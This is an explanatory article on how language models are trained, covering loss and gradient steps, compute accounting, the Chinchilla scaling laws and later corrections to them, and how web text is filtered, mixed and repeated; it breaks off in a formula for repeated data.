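# The inputs of language model training: data, compute, hyperparameters, architecture and human preferences

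## How training turns inputs into weights, and weights into answers

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes, for every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that have been trained further. A model's rules for making predictions are contained in its parameters, also called weights, rather than written by people. The weights are numbers, billions of them in a large model, that start out random and that training adjusts until the predictions are good.

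Developers first split a very large body of text into tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model reads and writes. In pretraining, a network that starts with random weights predicts each next token of that text, and a procedure called an optimiser changes the weights slightly after every batch of predictions. The result is a base model, which can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then adjusts the base model's weights using example conversations, people's judgements of its answers and tasks that a computer can check. In the final stage, inference, the developer runs the finished model with fixed weights to answer users.

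Training a language model takes five inputs. Data is the text the model learns from. Architecture is the design of the network, including which operations it performs, in what order and at what sizes. Hyperparameters are settings that people choose, such as how far each update moves the weights. Compute is the amount of arithmetic used in training. Human preferences are records of which answers people thought better, and they are used only after pretraining.

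### From text to probabilities

Karpathy's *microgpt* carries out the whole process in 200 lines of Python. It trains on about 32,000 first names and then makes up new ones, such as "kamon" and "karia". Its vocabulary has 27 tokens, one for each letter and one that marks the start and end of a name. Large models use longer tokens, built by an algorithm called byte pair encoding. It merges characters that often occur together, so that a common word becomes a single token and a rare word breaks into several. This increases the vocabulary to about 100,000 tokens and lets the model cover more text in the same number of positions.

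The network looks up a list of weights for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Some parts of a layer mix in information from earlier tokens, and other parts transform each position separately. The network then outputs one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities are positive and add up to 1.

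Training also needs a measure of how bad the predictions are, called the loss. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, averaged over many tokens. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and the loss is calculated from the probability it gives to "chocolate". A probability of 1 would mean a loss of 0, while 0.5 would mean a loss of 0.69 and 0.01 a loss of 4.6.

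The logarithm comes from a statistical method called maximum likelihood. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) explains the method with a coin. If 17 of 20 tosses land heads, the natural estimate for the probability of heads is 0.85, because that value makes the observed result most probable. Training likewise looks for the weights that make the actual text most probable. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum.

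Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, the number of equally likely options that would produce the same loss. Karpathy's program starts at a loss of about 3.3, equivalent to guessing at random among 27 tokens. After 1,000 steps the loss is about 2.37, a perplexity of about 11.

Researchers often report the loss itself, calling it log-perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed it as a shared yardstick for AI companies and published figures for the models of OpenAI, where Pachocki is chief scientist. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The differences look small compared with the change in what the models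 can do.

Such figures are informative only when measured on text that the model did not train on, since a network can memorise its training examples and still fail on new ones. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes how OpenAI used a fixed set of held-out code from its own codebase. Comparing companies is harder because scores also depend on the tokenizer and the training data, as *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes. Suppose one model splits "ice cream" into two tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69 per token. Another model has a single token for "ice cream" and gives it a probability of 0.25. Its loss per token is 1.39, even though the two predictions are equally good.

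### One training step

Suppose a model's vocabulary has only three tokens, "chocolate", "tea" and "rain", and the text so far is "I really like". The earlier layers have reduced this text to a single number, 2, and the last layer has one weight for each token. A token's score is its weight times 2. With its random starting weights, the model gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.20, "tea" 0.50 and "rain" 0.30. The training text continues with "chocolate", so the loss is −ln 0.20, or 1.61.

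Each weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight rises, so it shows which way to change the weight to reduce the loss. With softmax and this loss, the gradient on a token's score equals the probability the model gave that token, minus 1 if the token was the right one. In this example, the gradients on the scores are −0.80, 0.50 and 0.30. Each score is twice a weight, so the gradients on the weights are twice as large. The optimiser then multiplies each weight's gradient by the learning rate, a hyperparameter set to 0.05 here, and subtracts the result from the weight.

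| Next token | Probability before | Gradient on its weight | Change in the weight | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chocolate (correct) | 0.20 | −1.6 | +0.08 | 0.24 |
| tea | 0.50 | +1.0 | −0.05 | 0.47 |
| rain | 0.30 | +0.6 | −0.03 | 0.29 |

The loss falls from 1.61 to 1.42. A much larger learning rate would cut it further on this sentence but raise it on others. At a rate of 5, "chocolate" would have a probability close to 1, and the next time "tea" followed the same words, the loss would be about 25.

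In a real network, many layers lie between most weights and the loss. Backpropagation finds the gradients by starting at the loss and working backwards, multiplying the rates of change along each path and adding the results across paths. In a small example from Karpathy, L = a × b + a, with a = 2 and b = 3, so L is 8. Here a affects L through the product a × b at a rate of 3, and directly at a rate of 1. These add up to a gradient of 4, so raising a by 0.001 raises L by about 0.004. The gradient on b is 2.

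Practical optimisers refine the plain subtraction. Adam, which Karpathy's program uses, keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients and of their squares, and uses them to smooth the step and adjust its size for each weight. Large runs also average the gradient over far more text at each step, using millions of tokens where Karpathy's program uses one name.

### What each input fixes

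The data determines what a model can learn. Replacing the file of names with a file of city names or short poems makes Karpathy's program produce those instead, with no other change to the code.

Architecture determines which functions the weights can express. Hanada compares choosing an architecture to choosing between a straight line and a cubic curve to fit points on a graph. A line stays straight whatever its slope and intercept. Karpathy's network accepts at most 16 tokens at a time, so no values of its 4,192 weights could make a letter depend on another letter 20 places back.

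Hyperparameters control how training changes the weights. Karpathy's learning rate starts at 0.01 and falls linearly towards zero over the run, and two other settings determine how far back Adam's running averages reach. With other values, the same network trained on the same names would end up with different weights. Karpathy warns that a bad choice at large scale can waste millions of dollars. The right values depend on model size, batch size and the make-up of the data. Teams therefore run many small experiments before a large training run.

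Compute limits how many updates the developer can run and how large each one can be. Karpathy's run takes about a minute on a laptop and stops after 1,000 of the roughly 32,000 names in the file.

These inputs overlap. The width and depth of a network are part of its architecture, but they also determine how much compute each token takes to process. Batch size, a hyperparameter, determines the number of updates for a fixed amount of text.

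### Counting the computation

Training compute is usually estimated as C = 6ND, where C is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, explains the factor of 6. For each token, the forward pass, which produces the predictions, takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which produces the gradients, takes four. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) explains that the backward pass takes twice as many operations because it computes gradients for both the weights and the inputs to each layer. The input gradients are needed to continue the calculation to the previous layer.

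For a model of 8 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens, the rule gives

C = 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (160 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP.

A machine that sustained a million billion operations per second would need about 89 days for this computation. With batches of 4 million tokens, the run consists of 40,000 updates at roughly 1.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP each. The same amount of compute could train a model half the size on twice as much text. To estimate which split gives the lower loss, researchers use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs.

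The rule is an approximation. It ignores the part of attention (the operation that mixes in earlier tokens) whose compute grows with the length of the text. The Megatron-LM paper puts this extra compute at s/(6h) of the rest of a layer's compute, where s is the number of tokens the network reads at once and h is its width. For a width of 4,096 and texts of 8,192 tokens, that is a third. Some developers also repeat the forward pass during the backward pass to save memory, which raises the rule's multiplier from 6 to 8. For models that use only some of their weights on each token, N should count only those weights.

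Compute also gives researchers a common unit for improvements of other kinds. Suppose a laboratory finds a better optimiser or a better network design. Its compute-equivalent gain is the number of times more compute the old method would need to match the new one:

- Old method: loss of 2.5 after 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP.
- New method: loss of 2.5 after 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, a compute-equivalent gain of 4.

The gain can vary with scale, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines it as a function f(C): the new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C. An invention might give a gain of 1.5 times in a small run and 4 times in a large one. A multiplier is therefore incomplete without the scale at which it was measured. It can also mislead over time, because the same invention will seem to give a larger gain each year as laboratories train larger models.

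Davidson and colleagues introduced the measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), for improvements that developers add after the main training run. Their method compares a smaller model that has the improvement with a larger model that lacks it. If the smaller model took 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, the larger one took 10²², and the smaller one scores higher on a benchmark, the improvement is worth at least a factor of 5 in training compute on that benchmark. Ideally the two models differ only in size, amount of data and the improvement itself, but published models rarely match that closely. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) states that its estimates cannot account for differences in training data, and developers often keep the details of their training private. Some gains attributed to better algorithms may therefore come from better training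 text.

### From base model to assistant

A base model treats a question as the opening of a document and continues it with text that is likely given its training data, perhaps more questions. Karpathy describes two steps that turn it into a chatbot. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer replaces the web pages and books with carefully chosen conversations and continues training with the same loss and the same kind of update. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, something scores them, and the updates make high-scoring answers more probable. The score can come from people, an automatic check, or a second model, such as a reward model trained on human preferences.

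Reinforcement learning takes more arithmetic per token than the 6ND rule suggests, although how much more depends on what is counted. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) applies the factor of 6 to each token processed. *Neural Thickets* (2026) arrives at a factor of 8 for GRPO, a common algorithm that also runs a reference copy of the model on every answer, and 14 for PPO, an algorithm that trains an additional network.

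Pretraining loss doesn't reflect any of this later work. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it measures only how well the raw pretrained model compresses text. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

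It is harder to say what post-training did to o3's weights. According to Raschka, pretraining supplies the knowledge and post-training gives the model access to it. Kaplan, chief science officer at the AI company Anthropic, describes reinforcement learning as teaching models to solve science problems and write code, which sounds more like adding new skills. A gain of 22 points at equal loss is consistent with either description.

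### How sampling produces an answer

A finished model computes only the probabilities of the next token. To get an answer, the surrounding program runs the user's text through the network, draws one token at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. It repeats this until it draws a special token that marks the end. The weights don't change during this process. In a chat, the developer's instructions, the user's message and the reply so far form one sequence.

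A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides all the scores by the temperature before it applies softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. In the three-token example after its update, a temperature of 0.5 would raise "tea" from 47 to 60 per cent and lower "chocolate" from 24 to 16. When the temperature is close to zero, the program picks the most probable token every time. Temperatures above 1 make unlikely tokens more probable.

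Because of the random draw, the same question can get different answers. An early draw also affects everything after it, since the network computes each new token from the text so far. The procedure doesn't check tokens against the facts. Karpathy's program produces "karia" because those letters plausibly follow one another in names, and a chatbot can produce a false statement in the same way. Each token takes another forward pass, about 16 billion operations for a model with 8 billion parameters, so a long answer takes more computation than a short one.

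## How compute is divided between model size and training data

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of it. Developers use scaling laws to choose the balance. Following one such law was expensive for several laboratories between 2020 and 2022, because it led them to build models far too large for the amount of text they trained on.

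### The loss formula

The most widely used law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a DeepMind study usually called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is again the number of parameters, D is again the number of training tokens, and ^ means "to the power of". The other five values come from the fit.

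E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. Many different words can follow "I really like", so no model can reach a loss of zero on real text. The size term, A/N^a, is the extra loss from the model having only N parameters, no matter how long it is trained. The data term, B/D^b, is the extra loss from stopping training after D tokens.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. For 8 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens, these constants give a loss of 1.82 + 0.17 + 0.17, or 2.16. E applies only to DeepMind's text and tokenizer, so OpenAI's log-perplexities below 1 don't contradict it.

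### The best split for a fixed budget

Since C = 6ND, fixing C makes D equal to C/(6N), and the loss depends on N alone:

L(N) = E + A/N^a + B × (6N/C)^b

A larger N lowers the size term and raises the data term. The loss is lowest where a small change in N moves the two terms by equal and opposite amounts. Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying by N gives the condition

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

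and solving for N and D gives

N = G × (C/6)^(b/(a+b)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(a/(a+b)), where G = (aA/bB)^(1/(a+b)).

With the refitted constants, G is 0.12 and the two exponents are 0.513 for N and 0.487 for D. For the earlier example's budget of 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, C/6 is 1.28 × 10²¹. The best model therefore has about 7.9 billion parameters and trains on about 162 billion tokens, roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Other ways of spending the same compute give a higher loss:

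| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 640 billion | 320 | 0.281 | 0.100 | 2.198 |
| 4 billion | 320 billion | 80 | 0.221 | 0.129 | 2.167 |
| 8 billion | 160 billion | 20 | 0.173 | 0.166 | 2.157 |
| 16 billion | 80 billion | 5 | 0.136 | 0.214 | 2.168 |
| 32 billion | 40 billion | 1.25 | 0.107 | 0.276 | 2.200 |

With a fixed compute budget, loss changes little near the best model size. If a model is half or twice that size, the best split between model size and training data could have reached the same loss with about 15 per cent less compute. If the model is four times too large or too small, the best split would have needed only about half the compute.

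### From larger models to more text

The first influential answer favoured large models. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They found that, as compute C increases, the best model size N grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of training data D grows as C^0.27. A developer with ten times as much compute should therefore make the model about 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much text. They advised training very large models and stopping long before the loss levelled off.

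Many laboratories increased model size but kept training data near 300 billion tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on the same number of tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens, or about half a token per parameter.

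Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they set nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and fitted a parabola to the losses to find the best size. Third, they fitted the formula above to all the results. In the three estimates, the best model size N grew as compute to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate. In their estimates, a model of 1 billion parameters needs 20 billion tokens, one of 10 billion needs 205 billion, and one of 67 billion needs 1.5 trillion. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from these figures.

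To test the result, the team trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of Gopher, with about the same compute.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
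| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four. The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, since Chinchilla also used a different optimiser, a modified tokenizer and slightly different proportions of the text sources. Two large runs also can't show whether the best ratio is 20 or, say, 40 tokens per parameter, but they are strong evidence that Gopher was too large. The refitted formula gives losses of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. By that formula, a run that divided compute well between model size and data could have matched Gopher with half the compute.

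### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap between their results and the 2020 study's to the learning rate schedule, but later experiments showed that the schedule accounts for little of it. Their explanation was plausible because developers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a run, and the 2020 study had used one long schedule for every model, so its shorter runs stopped while the rate was still high.

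Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, recreated the older setup and then corrected one feature at a time, using over 900 training runs on models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. On a large collection of web text, the exponent for N fell as follows:

| Setup, with each change added to the ones above | Exponent for N |
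|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 study | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the final layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Fit the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser settings for each size, with no decay | 0.50 |

The starting value is higher than the published 0.73 because the 2020 paper corrected its raw estimate of 0.88 for batch size.

Leaving out the final layer, which produces the token scores, understated compute by about 10 per cent for the larger models and about 90 per cent for the smallest. Warmup, the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate rises from near zero, lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model in the 2020 study. Small models had to train for longer than they should have just to complete it. This inflated the estimate of the best amount of text at low compute budgets, so that amount seemed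 to grow slowly as budgets rose. The last correction mattered because small models with a very large batch size got only a few hundred updates.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. The 2020 study had left out embedding parameters, the lists of weights that the network looks up for each token. In models built like Chinchilla, these make up half of all parameters when the rest of the network has 10 million, but only about 1 per cent when it has 8 billion, so omitting them distorts the parameter counts of small models most. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate models in the size range of the 2020 study, left out the embeddings, and got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five tiny models and got 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without.

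The two explanations differ on how much parameter counting matters, partly because one starts from the raw exponent of 0.88 and the other from the corrected 0.73. Under both, the older exponent came from small models and from choices that affected small models most, and it gives no reason to prefer very large models at higher budgets.

### Correcting the Chinchilla fit

The Chinchilla paper's fitted formula implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, but the paper's other two methods gave about 20, which was also the ratio used to train Chinchilla. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 data points from the position and colour of the dots in one of the paper's figures, then refitted the formula.

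"Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt" found two errors in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models". The original paper had rounded b, the exponent in the data term, from 0.2849 to 0.28, which shifts that term by about 13 per cent for a run of 100 billion tokens. The program that searched for the best constants had also stopped too early, because the team had averaged the errors over all data points instead of adding them up. The DeepMind team confirmed this second error, which also explained the paper's implausibly narrow confidence interval for the exponent relating model size to compute. The interval was 0.454 to 0.455, which would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify.

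The corrected fit brings the formula back to about 20 tokens per parameter. For the budget of 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, the original constants give 5.6 billion parameters and 228 billion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. Using them would raise the loss only slightly at this scale, because the loss curve is so flat. The refit is still very uncertain, with a standard error on B of more than half its value.

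The rule of 20 tokens per parameter has held up well as a description of DeepMind's experiments. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the parameter counts in DeepMind's Chinchilla paper differed by as much as 15 per cent from those implied by its network designs. The ratio stayed near 20 with either set of counts. Adding a constant to every model's size, which is the same kind of error as leaving out embeddings, did change how the ratio varied with compute.

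There are more doubts about extrapolation. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in the popular parabola method, whose approximations are least tested when a and b differ. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, question the formula itself. Because it simply adds a size term and a data term, it treats extra text as equally useful to a small model and a large one. In their analysis of several hundred runs, raising N and D together lowered the loss by more than the two separate effects combined. They therefore raise the sum of the two terms to a fitted power:

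L(N, D) = (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k + E

The average error on their own largest runs, which were outside the range used for fitting, fell from 5.2 to 0.7 per cent of the loss. On another team's runs, it fell only from 2.5 to 2.3 per cent. At a loss of 2, an error of 5 per cent is about 0.1, which is ten times the loss added by choosing a model half the best size. At the compute of the largest current models, the two formulas give best ratios of training data to model size that differ by up to a factor of 100.

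### How the training text changes the best ratio

DeepMind fitted its constants to one main body of text. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues made 23 datasets from the same archive of web pages for a 2026 Meta study, *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They filtered offensive material, clutter or duplicates out of some datasets and had a language model rewrite others. They trained over 2,000 models and fitted the formula separately for each dataset.

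Both the exponents and the coefficients changed with the dataset. For one early version of the data, the best model size N grew with compute C as C^0.48. After the team removed offensive pages, it grew as C^0.30. With ten times as much compute, the best model for the first version is 3 times as large and trains on 3.3 times as much text, while the best model for the filtered version is twice as large and trains on 5 times as much text. At the compute used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the projected best model size differed between datasets by up to 14 times, the best number of tokens by up to 13 times, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters by up to 182 times.

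The figure of 182 may be unreliable. The largest models in the filtering experiments had 8 billion parameters and the longest runs used 40 billion tokens, so the projection extrapolates across a roughly 20,000-fold increase in compute. Every model also used the same learning rate and batch size, although Porian and colleagues had shown that untuned settings can distort the exponents. The fitted values of E in this projection range from 0.05 to 0.50, which is suspiciously low for web text. In the study's other experiments, which used up to 200 billion tokens, ordinary web text gave an E of 1.42 and a data exponent of 0.32, compared with data exponents of 0.16 to 0.23 in the filtering experiments. Some of the variation between datasets may therefore come from runs that were too short to estimate the constants accurately.

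Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents don't depend on the details of the data. On their account, the softmax function makes the data term fall as D^(−1/3), and the network's width and depth together make the size term fall as N^(−1/3). The best ratio of tokens to parameters would then be the same at every scale. It would equal the cube of the quotient you get by dividing the data coefficient by the size coefficient, so a dataset that raises this quotient by 26 per cent would double the best ratio. Even with fixed exponents, then, 20 tokens per parameter wouldn't be a universal optimum. The two sides disagree about whether the best ratio changes as compute grows.

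The refitted Chinchilla exponents, 0.35 and 0.37, are close to one third, but other results are further from it. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models of up to 600 million parameters on a newer open dataset and obtained E = 1.35, A = 205, B = 16,597, a = 0.283 and b = 0.435. Their 95 per cent interval for b, 0.40 to 0.47, excludes one third.

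These constants look very different from the Chinchilla ones, yet for 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP they give nearly the same answer, 7.4 billion parameters and 173 billion tokens. This is weak evidence that they agree at other scales. With a thousand times more compute, the constants from Qin and colleagues give about 490 billion parameters and 5 tokens per parameter, while the refitted Chinchilla constants give about 270 billion parameters and 17 tokens per parameter.

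Using constants from another study can reverse a recommendation. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) re-examines an earlier study of repeated text that took its basic constants from DeepMind. That study favoured smaller models trained on more tokens, but the same method favours larger models when the constants are fitted to 29 of the study's own runs.

There is also no simple rule for adjusting the ratio of tokens to parameters when the data improves. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek in which higher-quality data called for fewer tokens per parameter, whereas in Meta's experiments, removing offensive pages made the best ratio grow faster with compute. It is safer to refit the scaling law for each new recipe. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which describes an open family of models, does this for three architectures, using seven model sizes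 of each, trained at 10 to 160 tokens per parameter.

### What ten times more compute buys

When N and D take their best values for each value of C, the loss above E falls as C^(−ab/(a+b)). With the refitted Chinchilla constants, ab/(a+b) is 0.178, about half of a or b, because added compute must go toward both a larger model and more text. Ten times more compute makes the model and the text each only about three times larger, which shrinks each term in the loss above E by about a third.

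| Compute (FLOP) | Best parameters | Best tokens | Loss | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.7 × 10²¹ | 7.9 billion | 162 billion | 2.157 | |
| 7.7 × 10²² | 26 billion | 500 billion | 2.042 | 0.114 |
| 7.7 × 10²³ | 84 billion | 1.5 trillion | 1.967 | 0.076 |
| 7.7 × 10²⁴ | 272 billion | 4.7 trillion | 1.916 | 0.050 |

Every tenfold increase in compute removes 34 per cent of the loss that remains above E, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before. Halving the loss above E takes about 49 times more compute. The percentage removed by a tenfold increase varies less across studies than the best ratio of training data to model size. The constants from Qin and colleagues imply 33 per cent, and the theory of Liu and Gore implies 32 per cent. The filtered datasets in Meta's study gave only 21 to 26 per cent, but this was measured from their much lower values of E.

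The 2020 law had no floor term E, so it predicted that the whole loss would fall by about 11 per cent with each tenfold increase in compute. From 2.157, the loss would drop to 1.92, twice the drop in the table. Pearce and Song attribute the difference to the missing floor, the uncounted embedding parameters and the small models in the 2020 study.

Returns diminish even faster when only one of the two inputs grows. Under this formula, an 8-billion-parameter model can't get below a loss of 1.99 however much text it trains on, because its size term stays at 0.17. Meta still trained Llama 3 8B on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), since a small model is cheaper to run. With the refitted constants, the formula predicts a loss of 2.02 for 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. It predicts 1.97 if the same compute is spent on 81 billion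 parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens.

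## Training text: selection, repetition and synthetic data

Scaling laws such as the Chinchilla formula treat all training tokens as new and equally useful. But much of what a web crawler collects is spam, page menus or copies of other pages, and the supply of good human-written text grows more slowly than training runs do. Developers therefore select which text to use, train on the best of it several times, and use language models to generate more.

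### From web crawl to corpus

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes Dolma 3, the training text for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Most of it comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team took 104 snapshots, up to the end of 2024, and extracted the readable text from the page code. They then used simple rules to remove pages that were from blocklisted spam and adult sites, very short or very long, full of symbols or repetition, or not in English.

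| Step | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Extract the text | 252.6 billion |
| Apply the rule-based filters | 38.8 billion |
| Remove exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Remove near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Cut repeated passages | 9.7 billion |

To find near-copies, such as pages that differ only in a header or footer, the team used MinHash, which gives documents with mostly the same wording similar fingerprints. In the last step, the team looked for passages of 500 bytes or more that occurred more than once and deleted repeats, keeping at least one copy of each. This removed few whole documents but 14 per cent of the text.

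Only about 4 per cent of the original documents remained. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) reports a similar loss, from 5.4 billion entries to 148 million, in making a corpus from an archive of the Portuguese web. Removing copies cut that collection by 80 per cent, partly because the archive saves many news pages every day.

The Olmo team next used classifiers, small programs that learn from labelled examples, to sort the web pages into 24 topics and score each page for quality. The examples of good text were mostly chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations, and the examples of bad text were ordinary web pages. A high score therefore means that a page resembles a helpful answer. Researchers have no accepted measure of text quality, so they usually judge a filter by how well models perform after training on the text it keeps.

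The team also had to decide how much of each topic to use. It trained many 30-million-parameter models on 3 billion tokens each, varying the mixture, and fitted formulas that predict each task's score from the mixture. It then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average. The score was bits per byte, which is the loss on the correct answer (in base-2 logarithms) divided by the answer's length in bytes, so lower is better.

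To check the result, the team compared models of 1 billion parameters trained on the chosen web mixture and on the natural one. The chosen mixture contained far more science and software text. It improved the score by 0.056 bits per byte on average and by 0.209 on the task that gained most. Results worsened on 13 of the 54 tasks, by no more than 0.035 on any of them. The team had selected the mixture to improve this kind of score. Selecting for mathematics, coding or question answering produced different mixtures, so the best corpus depends on what the developer wants the model to do.

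Within each topic, the team dropped the lowest-scoring pages and repeated the highest-scoring ones, up to seven times. In its experiments, this worked better than taking a single copy of everything above a quality threshold. The final corpus also repeats code about three times and mathematical web pages about four and a half times:

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the final mix |
|---|---|---|
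| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion |
| Mathematical web pages | 34 billion | 152 billion |
| Papers in LaTeX format | 21 billion | 51 billion |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 2.5 billion |
| Total | 9.31 trillion | 5.93 trillion |

### How much text exists

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) give the best-known estimate of the world's public human-written text in *Will we run out of data?* They estimate that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, with around 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token. They get a median of 510 trillion tokens after allowing for uncertainty in each figure, with a 95 per cent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They then reduce the total because only 10 to 40 per cent of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on, and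 raise it because a model can train on the same text more than once.

The 2022 version estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would use all of it by 2024. In the latest full revision, Villalobos and colleagues (2024) raised the effective stock to about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Their estimate grew fivefold because newer research had shown that carefully filtered web text can be better for training than hand-picked collections of books and papers. Allowing for training on the same text more than once raised it by another factor of two to five. They now expect developers to reach the limit between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) gives the same range for the stock but says that developers could exhaust general-purpose public text before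 2027.

Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Qwen 3, a Chinese model family from 2025, used roughly 35 trillion, according to Ettinger and colleagues. Token counts for the leading models of 2026 are mostly secret. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that about half of notable models lack an estimate of training compute, including many of the newest leading ones. The highest estimate was about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If all of that compute went into pretraining, the model would have trained on about 56 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, or about 125 trillion at 100 tokens per parameter. The true number could be outside this range, since reinforcement learning takes an unknown share of the compute.

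The figure of 300 trillion understates how close these counts are to the limit. Without the allowance for repetition, the stock is only 60 to 150 trillion distinct tokens. It also covers every language and website, and a single developer can collect much less. Villalobos and colleagues put Common Crawl at 130 trillion tokens, and the Olmo team extracted 8 trillion from it with a strict English-only process.

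### What a repeated token is worth

Token counts usually include repeats. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a model for Tamil, reports that training used 50 billion tokens, of which 39.4 billion were unique.

Muennighoff and colleagues introduced the first widely used law for repeated text in 2023. According to a summary by Villalobos and colleagues, repetition could make up for losing as much as 75 per cent of the text, so four passes, or epochs, over a quarter of a corpus would work about as well as one pass over all of it. Four epochs became a common rule of thumb, but further passes helped less and less. The fitted law implied that repetition could make a corpus worth at most 3 to 15 times its size, and it used the same ceiling for every model.

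Qin and colleagues made that ceiling depend on the size of the model and the amount of text. They add one term to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(D + ηD')^b

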